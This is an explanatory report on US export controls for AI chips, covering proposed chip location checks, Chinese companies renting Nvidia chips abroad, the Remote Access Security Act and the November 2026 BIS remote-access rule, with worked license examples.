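A senior House Republican released the defense bill, which has more than 4,000 pages, on December 8. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In the Reuters article *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) describe new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They expected a House vote as soon as that week. The Senate would also have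 to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

Shepardson and Freifeld trace some of the momentum to revelations about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia audited in 2025. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

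If the defense bill became law on December 20, 2026, with the June amendment's deadlines, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by July 18, 2027, propose regulations by September 16 and issue a final rule by December 20. Under the original 180-day deadline, the requirement would have been due on June 18.

### Security flaws and feasibility

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could make American chips less secure and so harm the systems they power, including those in allied countries that rely on US technology.

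Any new way to communicate with a chip carries some risk because an attacker can try to misuse it, but the amount of risk depends on the design. Firmware that only signs a random number is much less useful to an attacker than firmware that accepts a shutdown command. The June text leans toward the safer design. Attestations or audits would add nothing to the chip.

The industry has also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this."

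Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Still, the account is consistent with the H100 prototype and Nvidia's work on estimating location. The association's objection is stronger if "untested" means untested at scale.

### Cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee's version would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 through 2031, the equivalent of ten employees at $240,000 a year each. They would write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. The office doesn't list investigating failed signal checks among their tasks.

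The budget office expects the bill's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year. That estimate covers only the duty of companies without a license to supply information on request, because conditions for getting an export license don't count as mandates under the relevant law. It therefore leaves out what chip makers would spend on firmware, servers and audits.

Supporters reply that the technology is cheap. The cost estimates support this claim, as a worldwide network of landmarks would cost up to $12.5 million a year, roughly the value of three servers in the Taiwanese smuggling case. Some of the bill's supporters would also profit from it. GeoComply, for example, could gain customers for its location technology. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it would have to carry out the checks and might lose sales.

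### Trust and future exports

China objected to these proposals well before any of them was law. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip designed for the Chinese market. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors through which anyone could access or control them remotely. In a company blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Reber accepted optional software that customers controlled.

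Lawmakers can fairly say that Nvidia was answering a different charge, because a location check is not a kill switch. But the customer wouldn't control a compulsory check either. A buyer who already distrusts the US government may not be reassured that the firmware only reports a location, particularly if Washington could ask for more in a later update.

Beijing objected again in July 2026, when the Senate package became public. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its reaction to all three bills. China has an interest in preventing checks meant to keep chips out of the country, so its objections are weak evidence of how buyers in Malaysia or Brazil would respond.

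Supporters think checks could increase trust and exports. The 2025 bill says the checks might allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. In Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, Huizenga says the bill directly supports the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The June amendment does not guarantee the larger shipments. It requires Commerce to give Congress any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips with approved mechanisms, but the department could recommend nothing. The budget office expects the committee's version to lead BIS to deny more license applications. Shipments and denials could both increase if the checks reassured officials about some buyers and exposed problems with others.

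Huizenga's amendment makes some provision for lost sales. Commerce would have to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other export control powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis of its reasons.

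## Renting chips abroad before November 2026

Location checks can't detect renting, which was usually legal until November 2026. Chinese companies needed a US license to buy H100s but could rent thousands of them without one, because BIS did not treat supplying computing power over a network as an export.

### The advisory opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position on January 13, 2009, more than 13 years before it restricted AI chips. It did so in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the rules apply to a particular set of facts. BIS was replying to a letter it received in October 2008 about companies that let customers store data or run programs on distant computers. It reasoned that a provider of computing capacity doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer, so the service itself is not subject to the Export Administration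 Regulations (EAR).

The provider therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter if a foreign customer sent the results of its computations abroad, because the customer received the main benefit.

A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to a customer was still exporting them. US persons also needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

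Conditions on exported hardware could also limit who rented it. At the time, exporters could ship some computers without a license if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, even over a network. BIS wrote that such a condition still applied when the owner used the computer to provide a cloud service. But it made an exception for clouds that drew on many machines, where nobody could tell which one a customer was using. The exception fits modern AI rentals less well, because a customer that reserves 2,000 chips for several years is much easier to match to particular machines.

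BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to online stores whose customers ran software on the provider's server instead of downloading it. Foreign governments that would have needed a license to receive certain encryption software could use it on a server in the United States without one. DeButts (2014) counts this as the third opinion in the series.

The reasoning works well if the aim is to keep machines and technical secrets out of the wrong hands. Someone who rents an H100 can't take it apart, resell it or put it in a missile. But the AI chip controls were also meant to limit what foreign militaries and intelligence services could do with computing power, and they can still do most of those things with rented chips.

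### What needed a license

The headquarters test applied to buying chips, wherever the buyer was. It did not apply to renting them. Suppose a Chinese company has a subsidiary in Singapore that wants to use chips in a Norwegian data center. By 2025, the rules worked roughly as follows:

| Transaction | License needed? |
|---|---|
| The subsidiary buys the chips | Yes, because its ultimate parent is in China |
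| The data center buys the chips on behalf of the subsidiary, which will own them | Yes, for the same reason |
| The data center keeps the chips and rents them to the subsidiary to train a shopping assistant | No |
| A US engineer helps the subsidiary train a model, knowing that it is for Chinese military intelligence | Yes |

Renting chips inside the United States was at least as easy. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. BIS therefore had few ways to control who used those chips over a network.

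### The 2025 statement on training

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement updating its advisory opinions. It had concluded that access to advanced AI chips for training models could help D:5 countries or Macau with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement listed three activities that might need a license if the training was for a company headquartered in one of those places:

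- supplying chips to a cloud provider that would use them for the training
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a cloud provider already had
- providing support or services as a US person

A license was required only if the person involved had "knowledge" that the model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose or user. If Alibaba rented chips in Johor to train a model for online shopping, the data center would not need a license under the statement. The list did not include running a finished model.

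This condition is hard to apply to general-purpose models. A model that answers shoppers' questions may also be able to summarize intercepted messages, and the data center's operator may not know that anyone plans to use it that way. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", but the statement didn't require cloud providers to report their customers or how much computing they used.

BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List if they trained models that could support these uses, even if they had broken no rule. Companies whose data centers depend on US chips have good reason to fear being listed. *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the guidance documents BIS issued that day were not official rules, but showed that it intended to scrutinize all transactions in advanced chips.

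### ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech

A company filing revealed one of the clearest cases. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between Nscale, a UK company that rents out AI computing, and Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Spring got access to more than 2,000 B200s, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, through an Nscale data center in Norway.

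Spring would have needed a US license to buy those chips, but renting them was lawful. Nscale earned 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring. When Nscale prepared to sell shares in the United States, its filings did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. An official reading those papers would have had to look up who owned Spring. Morales's article appeared in September 2026, almost nine months after 2025 ended.

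On December 1, the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Tencent would use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. That deal may now need a license under the remote access rule.

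Tan describes two other cases. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. A month later, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 B200s through a cloud company in Japan. Alibaba and ByteDance have also used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest large language models.

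Tan writes that these companies' rentals were legal and that customers often reserve computing for five to seven years. The companies did not need the false documents and dummy servers that prosecutors allege in smuggling cases. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations have also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

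Nobody outside the companies knows how much US compute China rents in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, is not aware of any cloud provider that gives the figure to the US government. King's estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

The upper figure starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers sold from 2022 through 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the computing that US AI labs use at cloud providers lowered the total to 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers lowered it to 9 million. This is all the computing available for rent, so China could use that much only if nobody else rented any.

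King based the lower figure on rentals reported by journalists and companies, and thinks the true amount is probably close to 670,000 if those reports are accurate. Even that amount would increase China's AI computing power by more than 60%. But it isn't a firm minimum, because some of the reported deals are for chips that customers will use later, and unreported deals aren't counted.

ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate the total at about 1 million H100-equivalents, which would add at least 80% to China's computing power. By either estimate, renting gives Chinese companies at least as much computing power as smuggling had by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at 660,000 H100-equivalents.

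A report from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, points to a similar amount. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, writes that it places about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips in US data centers. Most of that share is ByteDance, which the report expects to rent the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026. If both figures refer to the same date, the worldwide total would be at least

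60,000 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 460,000 Blackwell chips

A Blackwell chip has a little more than twice the TPP of an H100, so this comes to about 1 million H100-equivalents. The match with ChinaTalk's figure may be partly luck, because the estimate for ByteDance alone could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

Subtracting the chips that Chinese companies own from the total they need might also give a rough figure for renting. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst estimated that training and running China's AI models takes about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But the analyst admits that this estimate involves a lot of guesswork, and a 20% error in it would change the rental figure by 560,000 H100-equivalents.

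The New York Times used investment filings, trade records and industry data to study 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, reports that companies with Chinese customers or part-owners built at least 29 of them. This suggests that renting is common in the region, but a data center counts the same whether a Chinese customer rents one rack or the whole building.

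### The Remote Access Security Act

Some lawmakers wanted to give BIS explicit power to regulate chip rentals. A bill to do this passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package but stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a revised version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025.

The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, to let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

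The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, but the bill would not lower the standard of intent for a criminal conviction. A careless cloud provider might therefore face a civil penalty but not prison.

If the bill passed, BIS would still have to write regulations before it could use the law to restrict chip rentals. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, its proposed method and the economic effects, but it wouldn't need their approval. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks many online services may be unaffected because the bill requires a finding of serious risk (*US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

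The text on the House floor applied to any "foreign person", although Representative Michael Baumgartner said during the debate that the bill defined remote access as use by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS could therefore restrict a customer in France or Brazil if the Secretary found a serious risk. This helps explain why Tan found industry groups and foreign governments wary of the bill.

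The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the Senate version, S. 3519, in June. The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the House bill as before the Senate Banking Committee and shows no Senate vote. Early reports on the defense bill released on December 8 mentioned the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts but not the Remote Access Security Act.

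On June 26, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a smaller proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity to come forward. The bill might produce useful tips about suspicious customers, but a provider that earned most of its revenue from such a customer would have little reason to report it.

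### Whether BIS needed a new law

Lawler told the House that export controls on physical goods did not apply to remote access. Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said more carefully that the law did not "explicitly" cover it. The advisory opinions support both claims, since BIS had twice concluded that supplying computing wasn't an export.

Those opinions concerned the service, but BIS still controlled the chips. Tan argues that the agency could already restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to export licenses but hadn't done so. BIS had recognized in 2009 that access conditions on a computer could apply to its use in a cloud. It set such conditions in January 2026, when it opened case-by-case review for H200s bound for China. The terms in the Federal Register require the company receiving the chips to screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorized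 parties.

Before November 2026, most sales of AI chips to Malaysian data centers needed no license, so BIS could not attach license conditions to them. BIS could have required licenses by regulation, as it tried to do worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. Chips already exported without conditions would have been harder to control, although BIS's 2025 statement suggested that a change in their use could count as an in-country transfer.

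BIS issued the remote access rule without waiting for the Senate, which largely settled the question for foreign data centers. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency narrowed its earlier position. A company could still challenge the rule in court, and an explicit law would make the rule easier to defend.

The case for the act is much stronger for data centers in the United States. Under the bill, an engineer in Beijing who used chips in Virginia would be a foreign person with remote access, and BIS could require a license even though the chips had never left the country.

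### For and against renting

Representative Bill Huizenga argued against chip rentals, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". A customer needs physical chips for an autonomous weapon or some battlefield decisions. But Tan points out that renting is enough to train the most advanced models or analyze intelligence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, according to Rogelberg.

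Renting also weakens limits on chip sales. King cites reports that BIS caps H200 licenses at 75,000 chips per Chinese customer. A customer that reached the cap could rent more chips elsewhere, including Blackwells, which it couldn't buy at all. Tan adds that cheap access to US computing could help Chinese AI companies catch up with American ones, and that closing it off would give Washington more to bargain with when it decides whether to license chips for China.

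Supporters of renting reply that the chips remain in places where the United States has influence. If relations worsened, Washington could press cloud providers to cut off their Chinese customers in a day, but it couldn't recall chips from Shenzhen. Renting also earns money for American companies and their partners, and may keep Chinese developers dependent on US technology. Huang called remote access "a feature" of past policy, but his company sells the chips. If using chips remotely is no different from having them, a senator could also conclude that the United States should restrict both.

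A cutoff can't undo work that a customer has already finished. If ByteDance lost its chips in Norway, it could still keep any models it had trained on them. The threat of a cutoff is also weaker if nobody has identified the customer. This was a problem when data center operators had no general duty to ask who owned their tenants and officials might learn about a deal only from the press.

Tan says renting might help US intelligence agencies. Cloud providers generally say they don't look at customers' work, but they are technically able to, and US law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American providers. This argument seems strongest for data centers in the United States, which Chinese companies use least. Tan thinks these companies prefer other countries because US agencies can see less there.

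Some opponents of controls doubt that individual rentals matter much. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. This argument is weaker for Tencent's 15,000 B200s, and a large company can rent from several providers at once.

The drawbacks of restricting rentals are easier to see. China might retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it limited rare earth exports after the United States extended export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries. Countries such as Malaysia would lose business and might resent US rules for data centers on their soil. Those data centers could turn to Chinese chips, though China currently has few to spare. One argument for waiting is that Washington can use the threat of a cutoff only once, and using it early might speed up China's efforts to replace American chips.

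These are good reasons for caution, but every year of unrestricted renting let Chinese companies train more models and sign more long contracts. The rental market was also attracting investors, who had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese ties that build, supply and run Southeast Asian data centers, according to Faisal. The longer BIS waited, the more money businesses would lose from a cutoff.

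In November 2026, BIS restricted only foreign data centers, which Tan had warned in May would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips in the United States instead.

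## The license rule for remote access of November 2026

The remote access rule regulates foreign data centers by controlling the chips inside them. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. A data center that already has its chips needs a license before it takes on such a customer.

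BIS released the 132-page rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior public comment. Because the rule is "interim final," companies must comply with it while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027, and decides whether to revise it.

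The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension" of the headquarters test from buying chips to renting them. The agency argues that anyone who rents enough computing power can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

The 2025 statement had a similar aim, but its license requirement depended on knowing that a model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The new requirement depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing it gets. An operator can establish both more easily than it can predict what someone will do with a general-purpose model.

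### Why the license attaches to the chips

The new section of the EAR, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, can require a license to export, reexport or transfer a chip. It is an end-use control, so whether a shipment needs a license depends on what will happen to the chip after it arrives. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which differs from this legal mechanism.

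BIS had good reasons to regulate shipments. Its power under the Export Control Reform Act covers those three acts, and it had told cloud providers in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing capacity was not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the new rule "materially narrows" that position without entirely overturning it. By regulating shipments, BIS did not have to claim that a customer in Shenzhen receives an export each time it runs a program in Norway.

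As a result, the supplier or the data center has to apply for the license, not the Chinese company that rents the chips. The rule does not affect a data center that uses only Chinese chips that are not subject to the EAR, or chips that never leave the United States.

The license rule covers chips made abroad with US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which brings such chips under the EAR. An H100 made in Taiwan can therefore need a license even if it is shipped directly to Thailand.

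The legal argument is weaker for chips already in a data center, because nothing crosses a border when an operator accepts a new customer, and the chips may keep the same owner. But a change of end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer. If an operator stops serving a Norwegian bank and starts serving ByteDance, BIS can treat the change as a transfer and require a license.

An operator challenging the rule could reply that the chips still run customers' programs, and that BIS itself had said the customers receive no goods. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control rules from the ordinary procedure for challenging regulations in court, so the operator would have to rely on narrower grounds, such as claiming that BIS had exceeded its powers under the act.

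### The tests in order

A chip supplier can work through section 744.24 as a series of questions:

1. Is the product an advanced AI chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology?
2. Does the supplier know that the product will be used in a data center that provides computing to others?
3. Is one of those customers headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or does it have an ultimate parent there?
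4. Does the computing provided exceed 12,000,000 TPP at that data center, or across a group of linked data centers?

The supplier needs a license if every answer is yes, unless the computing is for a commercial recommender system. If any answer is no, this section doesn't require a license, although another part of the EAR still might.

For the first question, Morrison Foerster lists products classified under 3A090 and 4A090 and related entries ending in ".z". The list leaves out high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI chip), which has its own entry at 3A090.c.

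A manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. Normally, a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if US parts make up only a small share of its value, often less than 25%. BIS removed this allowance for covered chips when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. A company that puts US-origin chips into a foreign-made supercomputer may therefore need a license to reexport it.

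The second question is what the supplier knew at the time of the transaction. Suppose a server builder ships to a data center in April and learns in June that the operator signed a contract with Tencent in May. If the builder had no sign of the deal in April, the April shipment didn't need a license. Its next shipment probably does, because it now knows about the contract. Strong signs of such a deal would also count as knowledge under the EAR's broad definition of the term.

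The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This inquiry is wider than the third test. For example, renting to a company with a 20% Chinese shareholder would not need a license if the company's headquarters and ultimate parent were in Singapore, but the operator would still have to find out about the shareholder to be sure.

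### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

Reaching the threshold takes fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100, PCIe version | 12,104 | 992 |
| H100, SXM version | 15,832 | 758 |
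| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 |

334 B200s fill 42 servers at eight chips each, which is a small order for a cloud company. The best-known rentals are far above the threshold. ByteDance rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway, with about six times the threshold's TPP, and Tencent rents 15,000 in Japan, with about 45 times.

TPP measures capacity, so the length of the rental doesn't affect the total. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend is over the threshold, but one that rents 757 for five years isn't.

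In about five months, 757 H100s could provide enough computing to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The newest models need far more computing, so the threshold should make them harder to train abroad, but it allows the training of models that were impressive two years ago.

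The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". An ordinary internet connection presumably isn't enough to link two sites, since nearly every data center has one. But a cloud company that automatically moves customers' work between data centers in Oslo and Stockholm should probably count them together.

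A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers and have 7,000 without any of the ten needing a license. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would need to exchange results constantly over slow connections. It would work much better for running a finished model, since a single server or a small group of servers can answer each request. BIS says it wants to limit both training and running advanced models, but the threshold is likely to limit training more.

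How to count several Chinese customers in one building is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as computing supplied to "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 500 H100s, the first wording suggests one total of 1,000 and the second suggests two totals of 500. A cautious operator would add them together. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up computing key issues for public comment.

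### One data center and its customers

Suppose a Norwegian company opens a data center near Oslo and orders 2,000 SXM H100s from a US server builder. It plans to rent 1,500 to Norwegian businesses and 500 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software company.

The H100s are covered products, and the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. But 500 H100s have a combined TPP of 7,916,000, which is below the threshold. If the server builder has checked the customers and found no red flags, it doesn't need a license under this section to ship all 2,000.

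In March, the subsidiary asks for another 300 H100s, which would bring its total to 800, or 12,665,600 TPP. The operator needs a license before it provides the extra computing, even though the server builder has no part in this deal and the chips stay in their racks.

Other changes would have different results:

| Change after delivery | License needed? |
|---|---|
| The subsidiary rents the extra 300 at the operator's linked site in Sweden | Yes, because the total is 800 |
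| It rents the extra 300 from an unrelated company whose data center isn't linked | No, because the totals are 500 and 300 |
| A Norwegian tenant sublets 300 to the subsidiary, and the operator knows | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| A Chinese group buys a Norwegian tenant that uses 900 | Probably, because the tenant's ultimate parent is now in China |
| The subsidiary rents 800, all for a commercial recommender system | No |

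The operator could easily miss the purchase of the tenant, because the tenant would keep its name, contract and employees and might have no reason to mention its new owner.

The rule can also affect customers with no connection to China. Suppose the operator gets its license, provides the subsidiary with 800 H100s, and then orders 100 more for a Norwegian hospital. The test is whether the new chips will be used in a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. They will be, even though the hospital will use them, so the server builder appears to need a license for that order too.

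One large Chinese customer can therefore make the whole site harder to expand. This may be why Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. If the Oslo operator moved the subsidiary's computing to an unlinked building, the operator could receive the hospital's chips in the first building without a license.

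### Commercial recommender systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that someone sees next, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security.

This seems reasonable for a system that recommends products, but ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also train leading language models. If ByteDance rents 5,000 B200s to recommend TikTok videos, it could use the same chips to train a chatbot the following week. The training would require a license, but the operator would have to notice that the use had changed.

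The boundary is becoming less clear because companies increasingly build recommender systems from large models similar to those behind chatbots. An operator may also see only that a customer's chips are busy. The exemption spares ordinary businesses a license application, but it again makes the rule depend on what a customer is doing with its chips, which is hard to determine. It also gives dishonest customers a reason to describe their work as recommendations.

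### License review and deadlines

The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, including applications to let a Chinese company rent Blackwells in Norway. This is more lenient in one respect than its policy on shipments to China. In January, the bureau opened case-by-case review for H200s and weaker chips bound for China, but not for Blackwells.

The difference is defensible because the United States can still influence what happens to a chip in Norway. But case-by-case review makes the outcome hard to predict. An operator negotiating a five-year contract can't promise computing capacity until BIS has decided, and a bank may hesitate to lend for the servers.

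Data centers that already provided significant computing to these companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Applying by then isn't enough. The comment period closes 29 days before that deadline, which leaves BIS little time to revise the threshold or its definition of linked data centers before operators have to comply.

Operators that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". This threat is less direct than a fine, possibly because an operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips makes no new shipment and arguably no new transfer for BIS to license. BIS can still stop the operator from getting more chips.

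That would be a serious problem for a cloud company that plans to buy every new generation of Nvidia hardware. It would matter less to an operator that has filled its only building and has several years left on a profitable Chinese contract. Some operators might reasonably value such a contract more than future deliveries.

A separate 30-day savings clause covers shipments already on their way on November 19, subject to conditions. For example, a server on a ship to Malaysia when the rule took effect could qualify to finish its journey without a new license. The thirtieth day falls on a Saturday, and AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as Monday, December 21. Johnson writes that companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to get licenses, but the 90-day period applies to existing data center services.

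### Licenses for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when the data center has no Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

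BIS also restored its earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. Group D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule is gone, so the destination alone doesn't trigger a license requirement for exports to Norway or Japan.

The new requirement applies regardless of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so even one server can need a license. It also covers reexports and in-country transfers. If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur sells a server to another Malaysian company, the reseller now has to apply for a license.

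Smugglers probably won't comply, but licensing still gives BIS information it previously lacked. For ordinary sales to Malaysia, the agency used to learn about a shipment mainly from the export filing. Now it can first examine the buyer and the planned use, ask for a pre-license check, or attach conditions to the sale. But BIS may lack the capacity to do this well. It made only 54 pre-license checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025, before it extended licensing to these countries.

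Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is there, don't need the country license if someone files the required reports. The remote access test still applies to those companies, as four versions of the same Malaysian data center show:

| Data center owner | Customers | Country license | Remote access license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | Malaysian businesses | Yes | No |
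| Malaysian company | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes |
| US company | Malaysian businesses | No, with reports | No |
| US company | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | No, with reports | Yes |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who have to wait for licenses. It also gives a dishonest buyer a reason to pose as American. The exporter needs to establish where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based, because a US subsidiary or mailing address isn't enough.

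*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly and implies that the US-headquartered companies file them, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must do so. A US-headquartered company can also be the exporter, as when a US cloud provider ships its own servers to Singapore.

A server builder that ships to a cloud provider knows what it sold, when it shipped the servers and where it sent them. It may not know whether they are still there three months later or who is renting them. Its reports could help BIS count deliveries to US companies in the five countries, but only the data center's operator could provide a current inventory or customer list.

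Monthly reports should be much more current than the twice-yearly reports for Data Center VEU. A shipment on the first day of a month could appear in a report soon after that month ends.

### Why Brazil?

The four Southeast Asian countries are unsurprising choices, given the alleged smuggling through front companies there and the region's many data centers with Chinese customers. Brazil is harder to explain. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the rule gives no reason for including it, and the likeliest reason is a large data center under construction at the port of Pecém in northeastern Brazil, which TikTok plans to use.

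If that is the reason, the rule's two main parts treat the project differently. TikTok could use the chips for recommendations without triggering the remote access requirement. But the recommender exemption doesn't cover the country license, so a Brazilian company would still have to apply for one before importing the chips. BIS could then ask about TikTok's plans before the servers arrived.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. These countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. The department could also put the foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. A country's general trade with the United States could therefore suffer if its data centers fail to check their customers.

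### Chips made to order

A Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips could design its own and have a foreign factory make them. BIS had already tightened the checks on such orders in January 2025. A factory must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers, unless it can show otherwise.

The November rule leaves factories and chip packagers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. If a Chinese-owned designer in Singapore orders a chip from a factory in Taiwan, the factory may find it harder to treat the chip as ordinary. BIS says it wants more oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

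### Who wrote the rule

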